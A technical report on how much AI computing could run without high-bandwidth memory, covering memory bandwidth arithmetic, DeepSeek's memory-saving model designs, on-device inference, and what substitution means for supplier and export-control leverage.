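# How much AI computing could run without high-bandwidth memory, and what that means for control over its supply

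## How memory limits AI chips, and why HBM gives leverage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a form of DRAM, the main working memory of nearly every computer. It stacks several memory dies (pieces of silicon with circuits on them) right beside a processor. This lets the processor read data many times faster than it could from ordinary memory, and every leading chip for training and running large AI models relies on it. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all of the world's HBM. Buyers want more than the three companies can deliver, and the US government has restricted sales to China since December 2024. HBM therefore gives leverage to the companies that sell it and to governments that want a say in who builds advanced AI. The strength of that leverage depends on how much AI work could run on other memory.

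### Inside an AI chip

An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor (GPU), is a package of several dies. The logic die in the middle does the arithmetic, and HBM stacks line its edges. Both sit on an interposer, a thin layer, often of silicon, with far finer wiring than a circuit board. Within each stack, vertical connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry power and data between layers, and a base die at the bottom handles communication with the processor.

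HBM is fast because it uses a great many wires, each running at a modest rate. More than a thousand connect the processor to a single stack of HBM3E, the generation before the current one (Patel, Xie and Bennett, *Scaling the Memory Wall*, 2025). A circuit board has no room for that many, so they run through an interposer instead. The stacks also have to sit directly against the logic die, and only two of its four edges are free for them, because the other two carry traffic off the package. Once those two edges are full, designers can add memory only by making the stacks taller.

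Stacking memory dies is expensive. TSVs take up area on every die, and Patel and colleagues find that an SK hynix DDR4 die (ordinary server memory) holds 85% more bits per square millimetre than the company's HBM3. Each wafer switched to HBM therefore yields fewer gigabytes. Taller stacks are also more likely to fail. If each bond between layers succeeds 99% of the time, about 92% of stacks survive eight bonds and about 89% survive twelve. Real losses are higher because small flaws add up. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip.

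SK hynix, working with the American chip designer AMD, produced the first HBM in 2013. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, list the generations since, with the Nvidia GPU that carried each:

| Generation | Introduced | Bandwidth per stack | Largest stack | Nvidia GPU (stacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 128 GB/s | 4 GB | – |
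| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 GB/s | 8 GB | V100 (4) |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 GB/s | 24 GB | A100 (5) |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 GB/s | 24 GB | H100 (5) |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 GB/s | 48 GB | B100 (8) |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 GB/s | 64 GB | Rubin (8) |

Actual products can be above or below these figures. Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 GPU, carries eight stacks of only 36 GB each, 288 GB in all, but runs them faster than the HBM4 standard requires. Nvidia first advertised 22 terabytes per second (TB/s) for the whole GPU. In September it lowered the figure on its product page to 19.2 TB/s without an announcement, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026).

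### What capacity and bandwidth each do

If a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and working data exceed the memory capacity of one accelerator, the operator must spread them over several. Memory bandwidth limits how quickly data reaches the arithmetic units.

How much bandwidth a job needs depends on how much arithmetic it does with each byte it reads. Nvidia's H100 can do 989.5 trillion arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per second and read 3.35 TB/s, which is about 295 operations per byte (Singh 2026, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*). A job that does fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle part of the time, while one that does more keeps them busy and would not run faster with more bandwidth. The number of operations per byte needed to keep the units busy has risen because the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, by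 Ma and Patterson's count, while their bandwidth grew 17-fold.

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, is usually limited by computing speed rather than memory speed. It uses a lot of HBM, because the weights, the intermediate results of every layer, the corrections to the weights and the optimiser's running statistics all pass through it, but it does a great deal of arithmetic on each byte. Much of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets scored, consists of generating text, so it puts the same kind of load on memory as everyday use does.

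Inference, the everyday use of a model, has two phases. In prefill, the accelerator processes the whole input at once. It fetches each weight once and applies it to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), so computing speed usually limits prefill, as it does pretraining. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the accelerator must fetch the weights again for each new token.

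Each new token also depends on every token before it. Recomputing the whole conversation at every step would be far too slow, so the system stores two sets of intermediate results, the keys and values, for every earlier token. This store, called the KV cache, saves arithmetic, but every decode step has to read all of it again. For one user, with 16-bit weights, Singh finds that decode does about one operation per byte read. That is 1/295 of the ratio needed to keep the H100's processors busy.

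The usual remedy is batching. If the accelerator serves 100 users in the same step, it reads the weights only once for all of them. But each user has a separate KV cache, so as conversations lengthen, the caches make up most of the memory traffic and batching stops helping. Ma and Patterson add that operators often run prefill and decode on different servers, so they could also buy different memory for each.

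### Two formulas and a worked example

Two short formulas cover most of this:

Memory needed = W + B × c × k

Bytes read per generated token = W/B + c × k

W is the size in bytes of the weights that a step reads, B is the batch size (how many users the system serves together), c is the context length in tokens, and k is the KV cache size in bytes per token of context. The two expressions differ only in the division by B, because a decode step reads everything in memory once and produces B tokens, one per user.

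The value of k depends on the model's design. In most models, it is 2 (for keys and values) × layers × key-value heads per layer × numbers per head × bytes per number. Singh gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 70B, where k is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 330 KB per token of context.

DeepSeek-V3, a published model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, provides numbers for the formulas. It is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which means that its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own account, reports 671 billion parameters (another word for weights), of which 37 billion are active for any one token. It also reports 8-bit precision and a KV cache of 70.272 KB per token. At 8 bits, each parameter takes one byte, so the weights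 occupy 671 GB.

The reference workload is this model serving 100 users at once, each with 100,000 tokens of context, roughly the length of a novel.

For a single user, an MoE model reads only its 37 GB of active weights plus 7 GB of cache, or 44 GB per token. With 100 users, it reads nearly all its weights at every step. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes the routing, which sends each token to 8 of 256 experts. If 100 tokens were routed independently and evenly, the chance that none of them went to a given expert would be (248/256) to the power of 100, or about 4%. The system would therefore read about 96% of the experts in each layer at every step, so W is close to the full 671 GB. Real routing is less even, so the true share is somewhat lower. Memory has to hold all the weights regardless of how many are read.

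Each user's cache takes 100,000 × 70.272 KB, or about 7 GB. A hundred caches take 703 GB, and the weights bring the total to 1.37 TB. Each token requires reading 6.7 GB for a share of the weights and 7.0 GB of cache, or 13.7 GB in total.

Five Rubin GPUs hold 1.44 TB, which is just enough, and together read 96 TB/s. Each step reads 1.37 TB, so they can run about 70 steps a second, and each user gets at most about 70 tokens per second. At the 22 TB/s per GPU that Nvidia first advertised, the limit would have been 80. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* lists AMD's competing MI455X accelerator at 432 GB and 23.3 TB/s, so the limit for four of them is about 68.

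Real systems fall short of these ceilings because memory never delivers its full listed rate and an MoE model must also send tokens between chips to reach the right experts. Zhao and colleagues calculate that this traffic alone would cap DeepSeek-V3 at about 67 tokens per second over a common type of data-centre network, and at about 1,200 over Nvidia's fastest links. However, some systems guess several tokens ahead and check the guesses in one pass, which reduces the data read from memory per token.

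With 100 users, cache traffic overtakes weight traffic at about 95,000 tokens of context, close to the length in the example. Raising the batch to 1,000 would only cut the data read per token from 13.7 GB to 7.7 GB, and the memory needed would grow to 7.7 TB. Storing the weights and cache in half as many bits, a form of quantisation, would halve both the data read and the memory needed, though Singh finds that quality falls faster once simple methods go below 4 bits.

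The large models of 2026 are bigger than DeepSeek-V3. Patel and colleagues say that whenever HBM increases, developers enlarge models and context lengths until the memory is full again. Doubling W in the example raises the memory needed to about 2 TB, which takes eight Rubins instead of five. The larger model uses more HBM, but the speed for each user barely changes because the added GPUs bring bandwidth as well as capacity.

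### How other memories compare

A decode step reads everything in memory once, so the most informative figure for any memory is how many times per second it can read its entire contents. When the memory is full, this is the maximum number of tokens per second for each user. The table adds this figure to Ma and Patterson's ballpark figures for HBM4, LPDDR5 (memory for phones and laptops), DDR5 (ordinary server memory) and flash (storage that keeps its data without power).

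| Memory (unit) | Capacity | Bandwidth | Bandwidth per watt | Full reads per second | Usual cost per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 (one stack) | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 41 GB/s | 34 | High |
| GDDR7 (one chip) | 2–3 GB | 112–128 GB/s | no comparable figure | about 40–60 | Middle |
| LPDDR5 (one module) | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 17 GB/s | 3 | Low |
| DDR5 (one module) | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 4 GB/s | 0.8 | Low |
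| SRAM (one Groq 3 chip) | 0.5 GB | 80,000 GB/s or more | no comparable figure | 160,000 or more | Very high |
| Flash (one card) | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 0.1 GB/s | 0.001 | Very low |

The GDDR7 row, for the memory on graphics cards, is calculated from typical chip ratings of 32 data lines at 28 to 32 gigabits per second each. The SRAM row, for memory on the processor die itself, uses figures for an Nvidia inference chip from Hashrate Index, a data service for the Bitcoin-mining industry. LPDDR5X, a faster version of LPDDR5, is now common in servers. Hashrate Index lists Nvidia's Vera processor with 1.5 TB of it at 1.2 TB/s, enough to read the full memory 0.8 times per second.

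The cost column is a rough ranking, and price changes in 2026 have disrupted it. Ordinary DRAM prices surged in the second quarter, while HBM prices were lower than a year earlier, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026).

A heavy workload would run slowly on LPDDR5 unless it used far more modules than it needs for capacity. About 86 modules would hold the reference workload, but each user would get about 3 tokens per second, slower than most people read. Matching the five Rubins' 96 TB/s would take about 1,900 modules with 30 TB of capacity, more than twenty times what the workload needs. By Ma and Patterson's figures, those modules would draw about 5.6 kilowatts, compared with 2.3 kilowatts for HBM4 at the same bandwidth.

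GDDR7 can be read in full at least as often as HBM4, but its chips hold so little that the workload would need hundreds of them (about 690 at 2 GB each), spread over dozens of processors. SRAM holds even less per chip, so the workload would need around 2,700 chips. Flash has ample capacity, but it is slow, and it wears out under repeated writing, which rules it out for a KV cache that grows with every token.

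These calculations change for lighter workloads. A shorter context, fewer users or a smaller model reduces the data read from memory per token, and at some point cheaper memory becomes good enough.

### Cheaper packaging, same memory

In July 2026 JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, published a specification for Standard Package HBM4 (SPHBM4). It is a form of HBM rather than an alternative to it, because it uses the same DRAM dies as HBM4 on a new base die. SPHBM4 has 512 data signals instead of HBM4's 2,048 but runs each four times as fast, so the bandwidth is the same. Fewer signals can be spaced further apart, which lets the stack sit on an ordinary organic substrate with no silicon interposer. The connections can also be longer, so a designer might fit more stacks around one processor.

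Shilov (2026), in *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs*, attributes the saving to packaging. SPHBM4 could help chipmakers who are short of interposers, but it still needs stacked HBM4 dies from the same few factories. This report therefore counts it as HBM. If it lets designers attach more stacks to each chip, it may even raise demand for HBM.

### Who holds the leverage

HBM gives its makers leverage over price and supply, and governments leverage over who can build AI chips. Governments' leverage rests partly on how the chips are made. Memory companies make HBM separately and a packaging firm joins it to the processor later, so export rules can single it out, as AI Frontiers points out.

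Both depend on how few companies make HBM. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron account for 97% of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers. *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports estimated revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026 of 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron (the total is 101% because of rounding). SK hynix held 58% one quarter earlier. Samsung may since have overtaken it. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred these figures from regional export statistics, so they are uncertain.

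The DRAM market as a whole is only slightly more open than the HBM market. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 38% of DRAM revenue, SK hynix 29%, Micron 21% and the Chinese company CXMT 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). A buyer who switches from HBM to LPDDR or GDDR will therefore probably still buy from Samsung, SK hynix or Micron, the companies that supply HBM, which reduces the threat to their leverage. Governments' leverage is more at risk, because CXMT already makes ordinary DRAM in volume.

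Substitution here means either running a workload on hardware whose main memory is not HBM or reducing the amount of HBM the workload needs. No measure of how much AI computing could do this is ideal. The most practical is the share of installed AI accelerator power, meaning the rated watts of accelerators whose work could be done without HBM divided by the rated watts of all accelerators in service. Watts are comparable across very different chips, and power often limits data centres.

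Counting FLOP/s instead would include arithmetic that a chip cannot use in decode because it lacks the memory bandwidth. Counting tokens served comes closer to what users receive, but it leaves out pretraining and treats a token from a tiny model as equal to one from a huge model. Installed power is also a biased measure, as the LPDDR5 example shows. Work that moves to less efficient memory draws more power for the same output, so HBM-free hardware's share of installed power can grow faster than its share of tokens served.

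## DeepSeek's models: how design and precision cut the memory a model needs

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and long technical reports, so outsiders can work out what nearly every byte of memory is used for. The reference workload runs on one of these models, V3. DeepSeek released its successor, V4, in April 2026, in a large Pro version and a small Flash version, and V4.1-Flash in September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's report on the newest model, puts the model's KV cache at 890 bytes per token of context, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model and 79 times less than in V3. DeepSeek has also saved memory in other ways, though one of its design choices increases the memory a model needs.

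### Mixture of experts costs capacity

DeepSeek chose a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, which does little arithmetic per token but has to keep all of its experts in memory. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from DeepSeek and Peking University, compares a plain model with 4.1 billion parameters and an MoE model with 26.7 billion, trained on the same text. Both used 3.8 billion parameters per token. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the plain model scored 48.6% and the MoE model 57.4%. The MoE model did no extra arithmetic to get the higher score, but it had 6.5 times as many parameters to store.

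MoE saves little bandwidth in the reference workload either, since 100 users together call on nearly all of V3's experts.

### Smaller caches

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with V2 in 2024. An ordinary model stores separate keys and values for each group of attention heads. MLA instead stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer, called the latent, and the GPU rebuilds the keys and values from it using matrices learned in training. V3's cache takes 70.272 KB per token, which is 576 numbers in each of 61 layers at 16 bits each. Llama 3 70B stores 2,048 numbers per layer. Because decode reads the whole cache, MLA cuts the capacity and bandwidth the cache needs by the same factor. Rebuilding the keys and values takes extra arithmetic, but decode usually has computing power to spare.

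V4 goes further by merging the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. In about half its layers, it blends every four tokens' entries into one, using learned weights. It then uses a small index to score the merged entries against the current token and reads only the best matches (512 of them in Flash), a method called sparse attention. In most other layers, V4 merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the merged entries. It also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed to preserve recent detail. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro's cache is 10% of the size of that of its predecessor, V3.2, and V4-Flash's is 7%.

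*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that V4-Flash has 21 sparse layers and 20 heavily merged ones. For each token of context, a sparse layer stores about 160 bytes and a heavily merged layer about 4.5, so the total cache size per token, k, is roughly 3.45 KB, a twentieth of V3's.

Sparse attention reduces how much data a model reads for each new token, but by itself it doesn't reduce the memory capacity needed, since the next token might need any entry. With 100,000 tokens of context, V4-Flash holds about 345 MB per user but reads only around 50 MB of it for each new token, and most of that is the index. For such models, the c × k term in the formula for bytes read is an upper limit.

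In V4.1-Flash, only four of the 40 layers produce their own long-range cache, and 34 others reuse those four caches. DeepSeek also stores this cache at 4-bit precision, and simulated the rounding during training so that the model would learn to tolerate it (quantisation-aware training). The cache for the latest 128 tokens stayed at 8 bits because it proved sensitive to rounding.

The loss in quality is hard to isolate. DeepSeek calls the loss from the 4-bit cache marginal, and in the company's own tests V4.1-Flash clearly beats V4-Flash, for example by 74.2% to 54.4% on DeepSWE, which tests software engineering. But V4.1-Flash also has nearly twice the parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. A compressed cache should hurt most on long documents, where V4.1-Flash gained very little. On LongBench-V2, before the final training stages, it scored 45.2%,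 compared with 44.7% for V4-Flash and 51.5% for V4-Pro. V4-Pro's lead may simply reflect its size. DeepSeek also warns that the index could pick the wrong entries in situations the company has not tested.

### Four-bit weights

Each of V3's weights takes 8 bits. V4 uses 4 bits for each weight in its experts, which make up nearly all of the model. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open software for serving models, describes the format as suited to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin. Four-bit weights need half the memory and bandwidth of 8-bit ones, but they don't speed up the arithmetic yet because, according to DeepSeek, current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers.

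V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 2.4 times as many as V3, but they fit in about 800 GB, only a fifth more than V3's 671 GB. DeepSeek used quantisation-aware training for this model too, so the released model's scores should already reflect any loss from rounding.

### Engram: moving recall into ordinary DRAM

Language models use some of their computation for recall. An ordinary model, for example, takes several layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person. Engram, a module proposed by Cheng and colleagues, replaces some of that work with a lookup. It turns the last two or three tokens into an address, fetches a stored vector from a large table, and uses a learned gate to set how much of it to mix in.

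The addresses depend only on the text, so the system knows them before the GPU starts computing. It can fetch the vectors from the server's ordinary DRAM while the GPU works on earlier layers. Experts are harder to move out of HBM this way because the choice of expert depends on results the GPU computes as it runs the model.

Cheng and colleagues moved 5.7 billion of the 26.7 billion parameters in their MoE model from the experts into a lookup table, keeping the total size and amount of arithmetic unchanged. The MMLU score rose from 57.4% to 60.4%, and the score on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, rose from 50.9% to 55.9%. In smaller models, the best results came from giving the table 20–25% of the parameters not used for any one token. Models that gave it about 60% still matched the pure MoE model. Keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary DRAM slowed inference by less than 3%.

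These were small models, but DeepSeek has since put Engram into a large one. V4.1-Flash has 196 billion Engram parameters on top of 552 billion others, so about a quarter of the model can be stored outside HBM. Each token needs about 12 KB from the table. At 7,000 tokens per second, that is less than 100 MB/s, a tiny fraction of what a single DDR5 module supplies. During reinforcement learning, however, DeepSeek keeps the table in GPU memory because the servers' own memory was running short.

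### TurboQuant: compressing the cache of a finished model

DeepSeek's savings require training a new model, while Google's TurboQuant compresses the KV cache of an existing one. Rounding a cache coarsely usually works badly because a few numbers in each vector are much larger than the rest. TurboQuant first applies a random rotation that spreads each vector's content evenly, so every coordinate follows nearly the same bell curve. It can then round each coordinate to one of a fixed set of values (eight at 3 bits), chosen in advance without studying the model's data.

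According to *PolyKV* (2026), a paper on sharing caches between agents, the squared error with b bits per number is guaranteed to be at most about 2.7/4^b of the vector's squared length. That limit is about 4% at 3 bits, and each extra bit divides it by four. A further step uses one bit for the leftover error to remove bias from the attention scores, according to TechInformed's *Google publishes TurboQuant to ease AI memory strain*.

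Google Research's blog post *TurboQuant* claims a sixfold saving in cache memory "with zero accuracy loss", but the published results show a small loss at that level of compression. On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 50.06 with either a 16-bit or a 3.5-bit cache, and 49.44 with a 2.5-bit cache. The score was therefore unchanged at 4.6-fold compression and about 0.6 points lower at 6.4-fold. The advertised eightfold speed-up is also a best case. It compares 4-bit with 32-bit keys, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TurboQuant reduces AI LLM cache memory capacity requirements*, and most caches start at 16 bits.

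InfoQ's *Google's TurboQuant Compression May Support Faster Inference* (2026) mentions early community benchmarks that confirm large efficiency gains. It is harder to confirm that a model 80 times the size of Llama-3.1-8B would answer as well over 100,000 tokens, particularly one like V3, whose latents have already lost much of their redundancy. V4.1-Flash is some evidence that a large model can work with a 4-bit cache, but DeepSeek trained it to do so.

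Rival methods compress the cache more. AlgeriaTech reports that Nvidia's KVTC shrinks it twentyfold with an accuracy loss of less than one percentage point. These ratios can't simply be multiplied by DeepSeek's own savings. A cache already stored in 4 bits can't be compressed much further, and V4.1-Flash's cache is so small that shrinking it again would hardly matter.

### The savings in the reference workload

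The table applies the two formulas to these changes for 100 users with 100,000 tokens of context each. The first four rows are V3 with hypothetical changes, and the last two are DeepSeek's newer models as designed.

| Model | Weights | KV cache | Total memory | Read per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 as published | 671 GB | 703 GB | 1,374 GB | 13.7 GB |
| V3, cache six times smaller | 671 GB | 117 GB | 788 GB | 7.9 GB |
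| V3, 4-bit weights | 336 GB | 703 GB | 1,039 GB | 10.4 GB |
| V3, both changes | 336 GB | 117 GB | 453 GB | 4.5 GB |
| V4-Pro | about 800 GB | 49 GB | about 850 GB | about 7 GB |
| V4.1-Flash | up to 552 GB | 9 GB | up to 561 GB | about 4.5 GB |

The V4-Pro row uses a k of just under 5 KB, calculated the same way as V4-Flash's. The V4.1-Flash row assumes 8 bits for every weight, which may be too many, and leaves out the Engram table. The newer models read less than their total memory at each step because each token uses only 6 of 384 experts, so 100 tokens leave about a fifth of the experts unused.

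Shrinking the cache sixfold cuts V3's memory by 43%, using 4-bit weights cuts it by 24%, and doing both cuts it by 67%. The workload then needs two Rubin GPUs instead of five, with little change in each user's speed.

The effect is bigger with more users. At 1,000 users, V3 still reads 7.7 GB per token, while V4.1-Flash reads about 0.64 GB. V4.1-Flash's caches are so small that batching again reduces the data read per token, and most of the memory holds weights that all users share.

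With V4.1-Flash, cheaper memory also comes closer to being fast enough. Serving the 100 users at 20 tokens per second each takes about 27 TB/s with V3, or some 540 LPDDR5 modules at Ma and Patterson's figure of 51 GB/s per module. V4.1-Flash needs about 9 TB/s, or 175 modules. That is still five times as many as the model needs for capacity, so bandwidth remains the obstacle.

### Do the savings last?

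The standard objection is that developers and users fill whatever memory they save with longer contexts, larger models and more use. DeepSeek's models offer a partial test of this claim.

V3 accepts up to 128,000 tokens of context, and V4 accepts a million. A hundred V3 users with full contexts need about 900 GB of cache, while a hundred V4-Pro users need about 490 GB for eight times as much text. V4-Pro also has 2.4 times as many parameters as V3, but 4-bit storage offsets most of the extra memory they would need. For 100 users at full context, weights and cache together take about 1.57 TB with V3 and 1.29 TB with V4-Pro. DeepSeek has therefore used nearly all of its memory savings to give users a larger model and much longer contexts.

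Between April and September, the Flash models' parameters nearly doubled, from 284 billion to 552 billion, while their cache per token fell to about a quarter. With a full million tokens each, 100 users of V4.1-Flash need only 89 GB of cache. Longer contexts have not cancelled out the savings from cache compression here, but growth in the weights now adds almost directly to the memory needed. Developers can make the saving from 8 to 4 bits only once, and going below 4 is harder. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the model as significantly smaller than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two competing open-weight models, so growth in DeepSeek's smaller line probably understates the growth of models in general.

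The number of users may matter most, because each AI agent counts as a user. NVIDIA notes that agents carry instructions, tool outputs, code and logs from step to step. Several agents can also work on the same task. When DeepSeek ran V4.1-Flash as a team of agents on ProgramBench, a programming test, about 30% of attempts produced a nearly complete solution, compared with about 20% for a single agent. On eight reasoning-heavy tests, raising the model's effort setting from 25 to 100 increased its average score from 67.1% to 76.3%, and DeepSeek says the higher setting uses roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens. Cheaper memory makes agent teams and higher effort settings more affordable, and their better results give users a reason to use them more.

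Investors at first bet that more memory-efficient models would reduce demand for memory. SK hynix shares fell 6.23% the day after Google's TurboQuant post, according to AlgeriaTech. Ordinary DRAM prices surged in the following quarter, but too much else was happening to tell whether efficiency had raised demand. Even if efficiency does raise total demand, a company that cannot buy more HBM at any price still gets more output from the chips it has when a model needs less memory.

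## Phones, laptops and home graphics cards: inference that already runs without HBM

DeepSeek's savings help most on hardware with little memory, and most such hardware has never used HBM. Ma and Patterson rule out HBM for phones, and Sohail (2026) cites limited space and heat as the reasons in *Low Latency Wide DRAM Adopts HBM's Integrated Design To Enable On-Device AI*. Phones and Apple's computers use LPDDR instead, and home graphics cards use GDDR. Their owners can already run language models without HBM. How much work these devices could take over from data centres depends on how good those models are and how well a machine serving one person uses its memory.

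### Three devices and their speed limits

Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6, a phone processor released in September 2026, supports up to 24 GB of LPDDR memory at 10.6 gigabits per second per data line (Killian, 2026, *Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 Hits 5GHz With Neural Fusion Gaming*). With the usual 64 data lines, its memory bandwidth is about 85 GB/s. Qualcomm says the chip can run a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token.

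At the other end of the price range, Apple (2026) offers its Mac Studio desktop with up to 512 GB of memory at 1.2 TB/s. That is about the bandwidth of one HBM3E stack, with more than ten times the capacity. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top home graphics card, has 16 GDDR7 chips of 2 GB each, with a combined bandwidth of about 1.8 TB/s.

The table uses the formula for bytes read per token, assuming one user on each device and 4-bit weights. Qwen3 32B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses all its weights for every token. The first two rows leave out the KV cache, which is small in a short conversation.

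| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | Full reads per second | Model | Read per token | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (Snapdragon) | 24 GB LPDDR5X | 85 GB/s | 3.5 | MoE, 30 billion parameters | 1.5 GB | 57 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB GDDR7 | 1,792 GB/s | 56 | Qwen3 32B | 16.5 GB | 109 |
| Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) | 512 GB LPDDR5X | 1,200 GB/s | 2.3 | DeepSeek-V3, 100,000 tokens of context | 25.5 GB | 47 |

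All three limits are well above reading speed. The Mac is fast enough because V3 is an MoE model, so for a lone user the Mac reads only 18.5 GB of the model's 336 GB of weights at each step, plus 7 GB of cache. A model of the same size that used every weight would run at 3 or 4 tokens per second. MoE therefore saves far more bandwidth on a personal machine than in the reference workload. The graphics card has more bandwidth than the Mac, but eleven cards would be needed to hold V3.

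Bandwidth can also be used to check advertised speeds. Futurum Group's *Is Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 the Benchmark for Next-Gen Flagship Phones?* repeats a figure of up to 220 tokens per second for Qualcomm's 2025 phone chip. With about 85 GB/s of memory bandwidth, the chip can read less than 0.4 GB per token at that speed, or under 0.8 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Unless the software guesses several tokens at once, the figure must be for a model that is tiny or uses very few of its weights for each token.

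Apple says the M5 Ultra has up to 4.3 times the peak AI computing speed of its predecessor. That shortens prefill, but decode depends on memory bandwidth, which rose by only about half, from 819 GB/s, according to iClarified (2026).

Even a group of such desktops is slow when serving many users. Four Mac Studios with 512 GB each could hold the reference workload, but their combined memory bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s would give each of the 100 users at most 3.5 tokens per second, compared with about 70 on five Rubin GPUs. The real figure would be lower, since Apple's tests show four machines running up to three times as fast as one, rather than four times.

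### One user per machine

A data centre can share the memory that holds a model's weights among many users, while a personal device has to hold all the weights for one. With 4-bit weights and 100,000 tokens of context per user, V3 takes 343 GB on the Mac for one person. A server handling 100 people needs 1,039 GB, or about 10 GB each, so the Mac uses 33 times as much memory per user. HBM stores fewer bits per unit of silicon area, but even allowing for that, the Mac would use about 18 times as much DRAM silicon per user.

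The gap in data read is smaller, at 25.5 GB per token for the lone user and 10.4 GB on the shared server, but the ratio grows as caches shrink. Serving a lone user of V4.1-Flash takes at least 8.6 GB of reads per token with 8-bit weights, compared with about 0.64 GB when 1,000 users share a server. The cache compression that helps a model fit on a laptop therefore helps the data centre even more.

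Personal machines also sit idle most of the time. If someone generated 50,000 tokens a day, or more than 30,000 words, the Mac would finish in 18 minutes and sit idle for the other 99% of the day. A data centre serves people in different time zones, which spreads demand across the day. If its accelerators were busy half the time, their memory would be in use for about 40 times as long each day as the Mac's.

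People own phones and laptops anyway, so idle time costs them nothing extra if the model fits in memory they would have bought regardless. But Qualcomm's 30-billion-parameter example takes about 15 GB, which leaves only 9 GB for the operating system and every other app, even on a phone with the maximum amount of memory. Agents do more to weaken the argument that idle time makes local inference expensive, because they can work overnight. A Mac running V3 around the clock could produce up to 4 million tokens a day.

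Nobody appears to publish a reliable count of the share of tokens or queries that devices handle, and a model running offline leaves no record with its developer. As a rough estimate, 100 million people each generating 5,000 tokens a day on their own devices would produce 500 billion tokens a day. Five Rubins running the reference workload at their limit produce about 600 million tokens a day, so replacing that device use would take about 4,100 Rubins, or perhaps four times as many if real servers reached half their limit and were busy half the time. Nvidia sells millions of data-centre GPUs a year, so even very widespread casual use of devices would free only a small part of the HBM in service. Long-context agents serving many users at once put a much heavier load on data centres, and devices handle that work worst.

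### How long devices take to catch up

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 how far models that fit on one home graphics card trail the best models of any size. It fitted one trend line to the scores of the strongest open-weight models that could run on an RTX 4090 or 5090 and another to the scores of frontier models, then measured the average lag between the lines. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, it was 12.4 months.

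For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. By July, the best model scored 87%.

Epoch's data end in August 2025, and it warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. Its estimate also assumes a short context of 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, and Epoch estimates that their cache would take about half of an RTX 5090's memory. But Epoch's figures imply roughly 870 KB of cache per token, while Llama 3 70B uses 330 KB even at higher precision. Newer models with small caches should therefore leave more room for weights than Epoch assumed.

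According to a more recent figure from Epoch AI, the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch's own capabilities index. Open-weight models that fit on a single card must trail by at least that much on average on the same index, because the comparison already includes them.

Evidence for other devices is thinner. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, tracks the best open-weight model that a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory could run. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. The 2026 model is DeepSeek's V4-Flash with many of its weights cut to about 2 bits. If the score of 47 is for the model as DeepSeek released it, it overstates the quality of the version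 that runs on the laptop.

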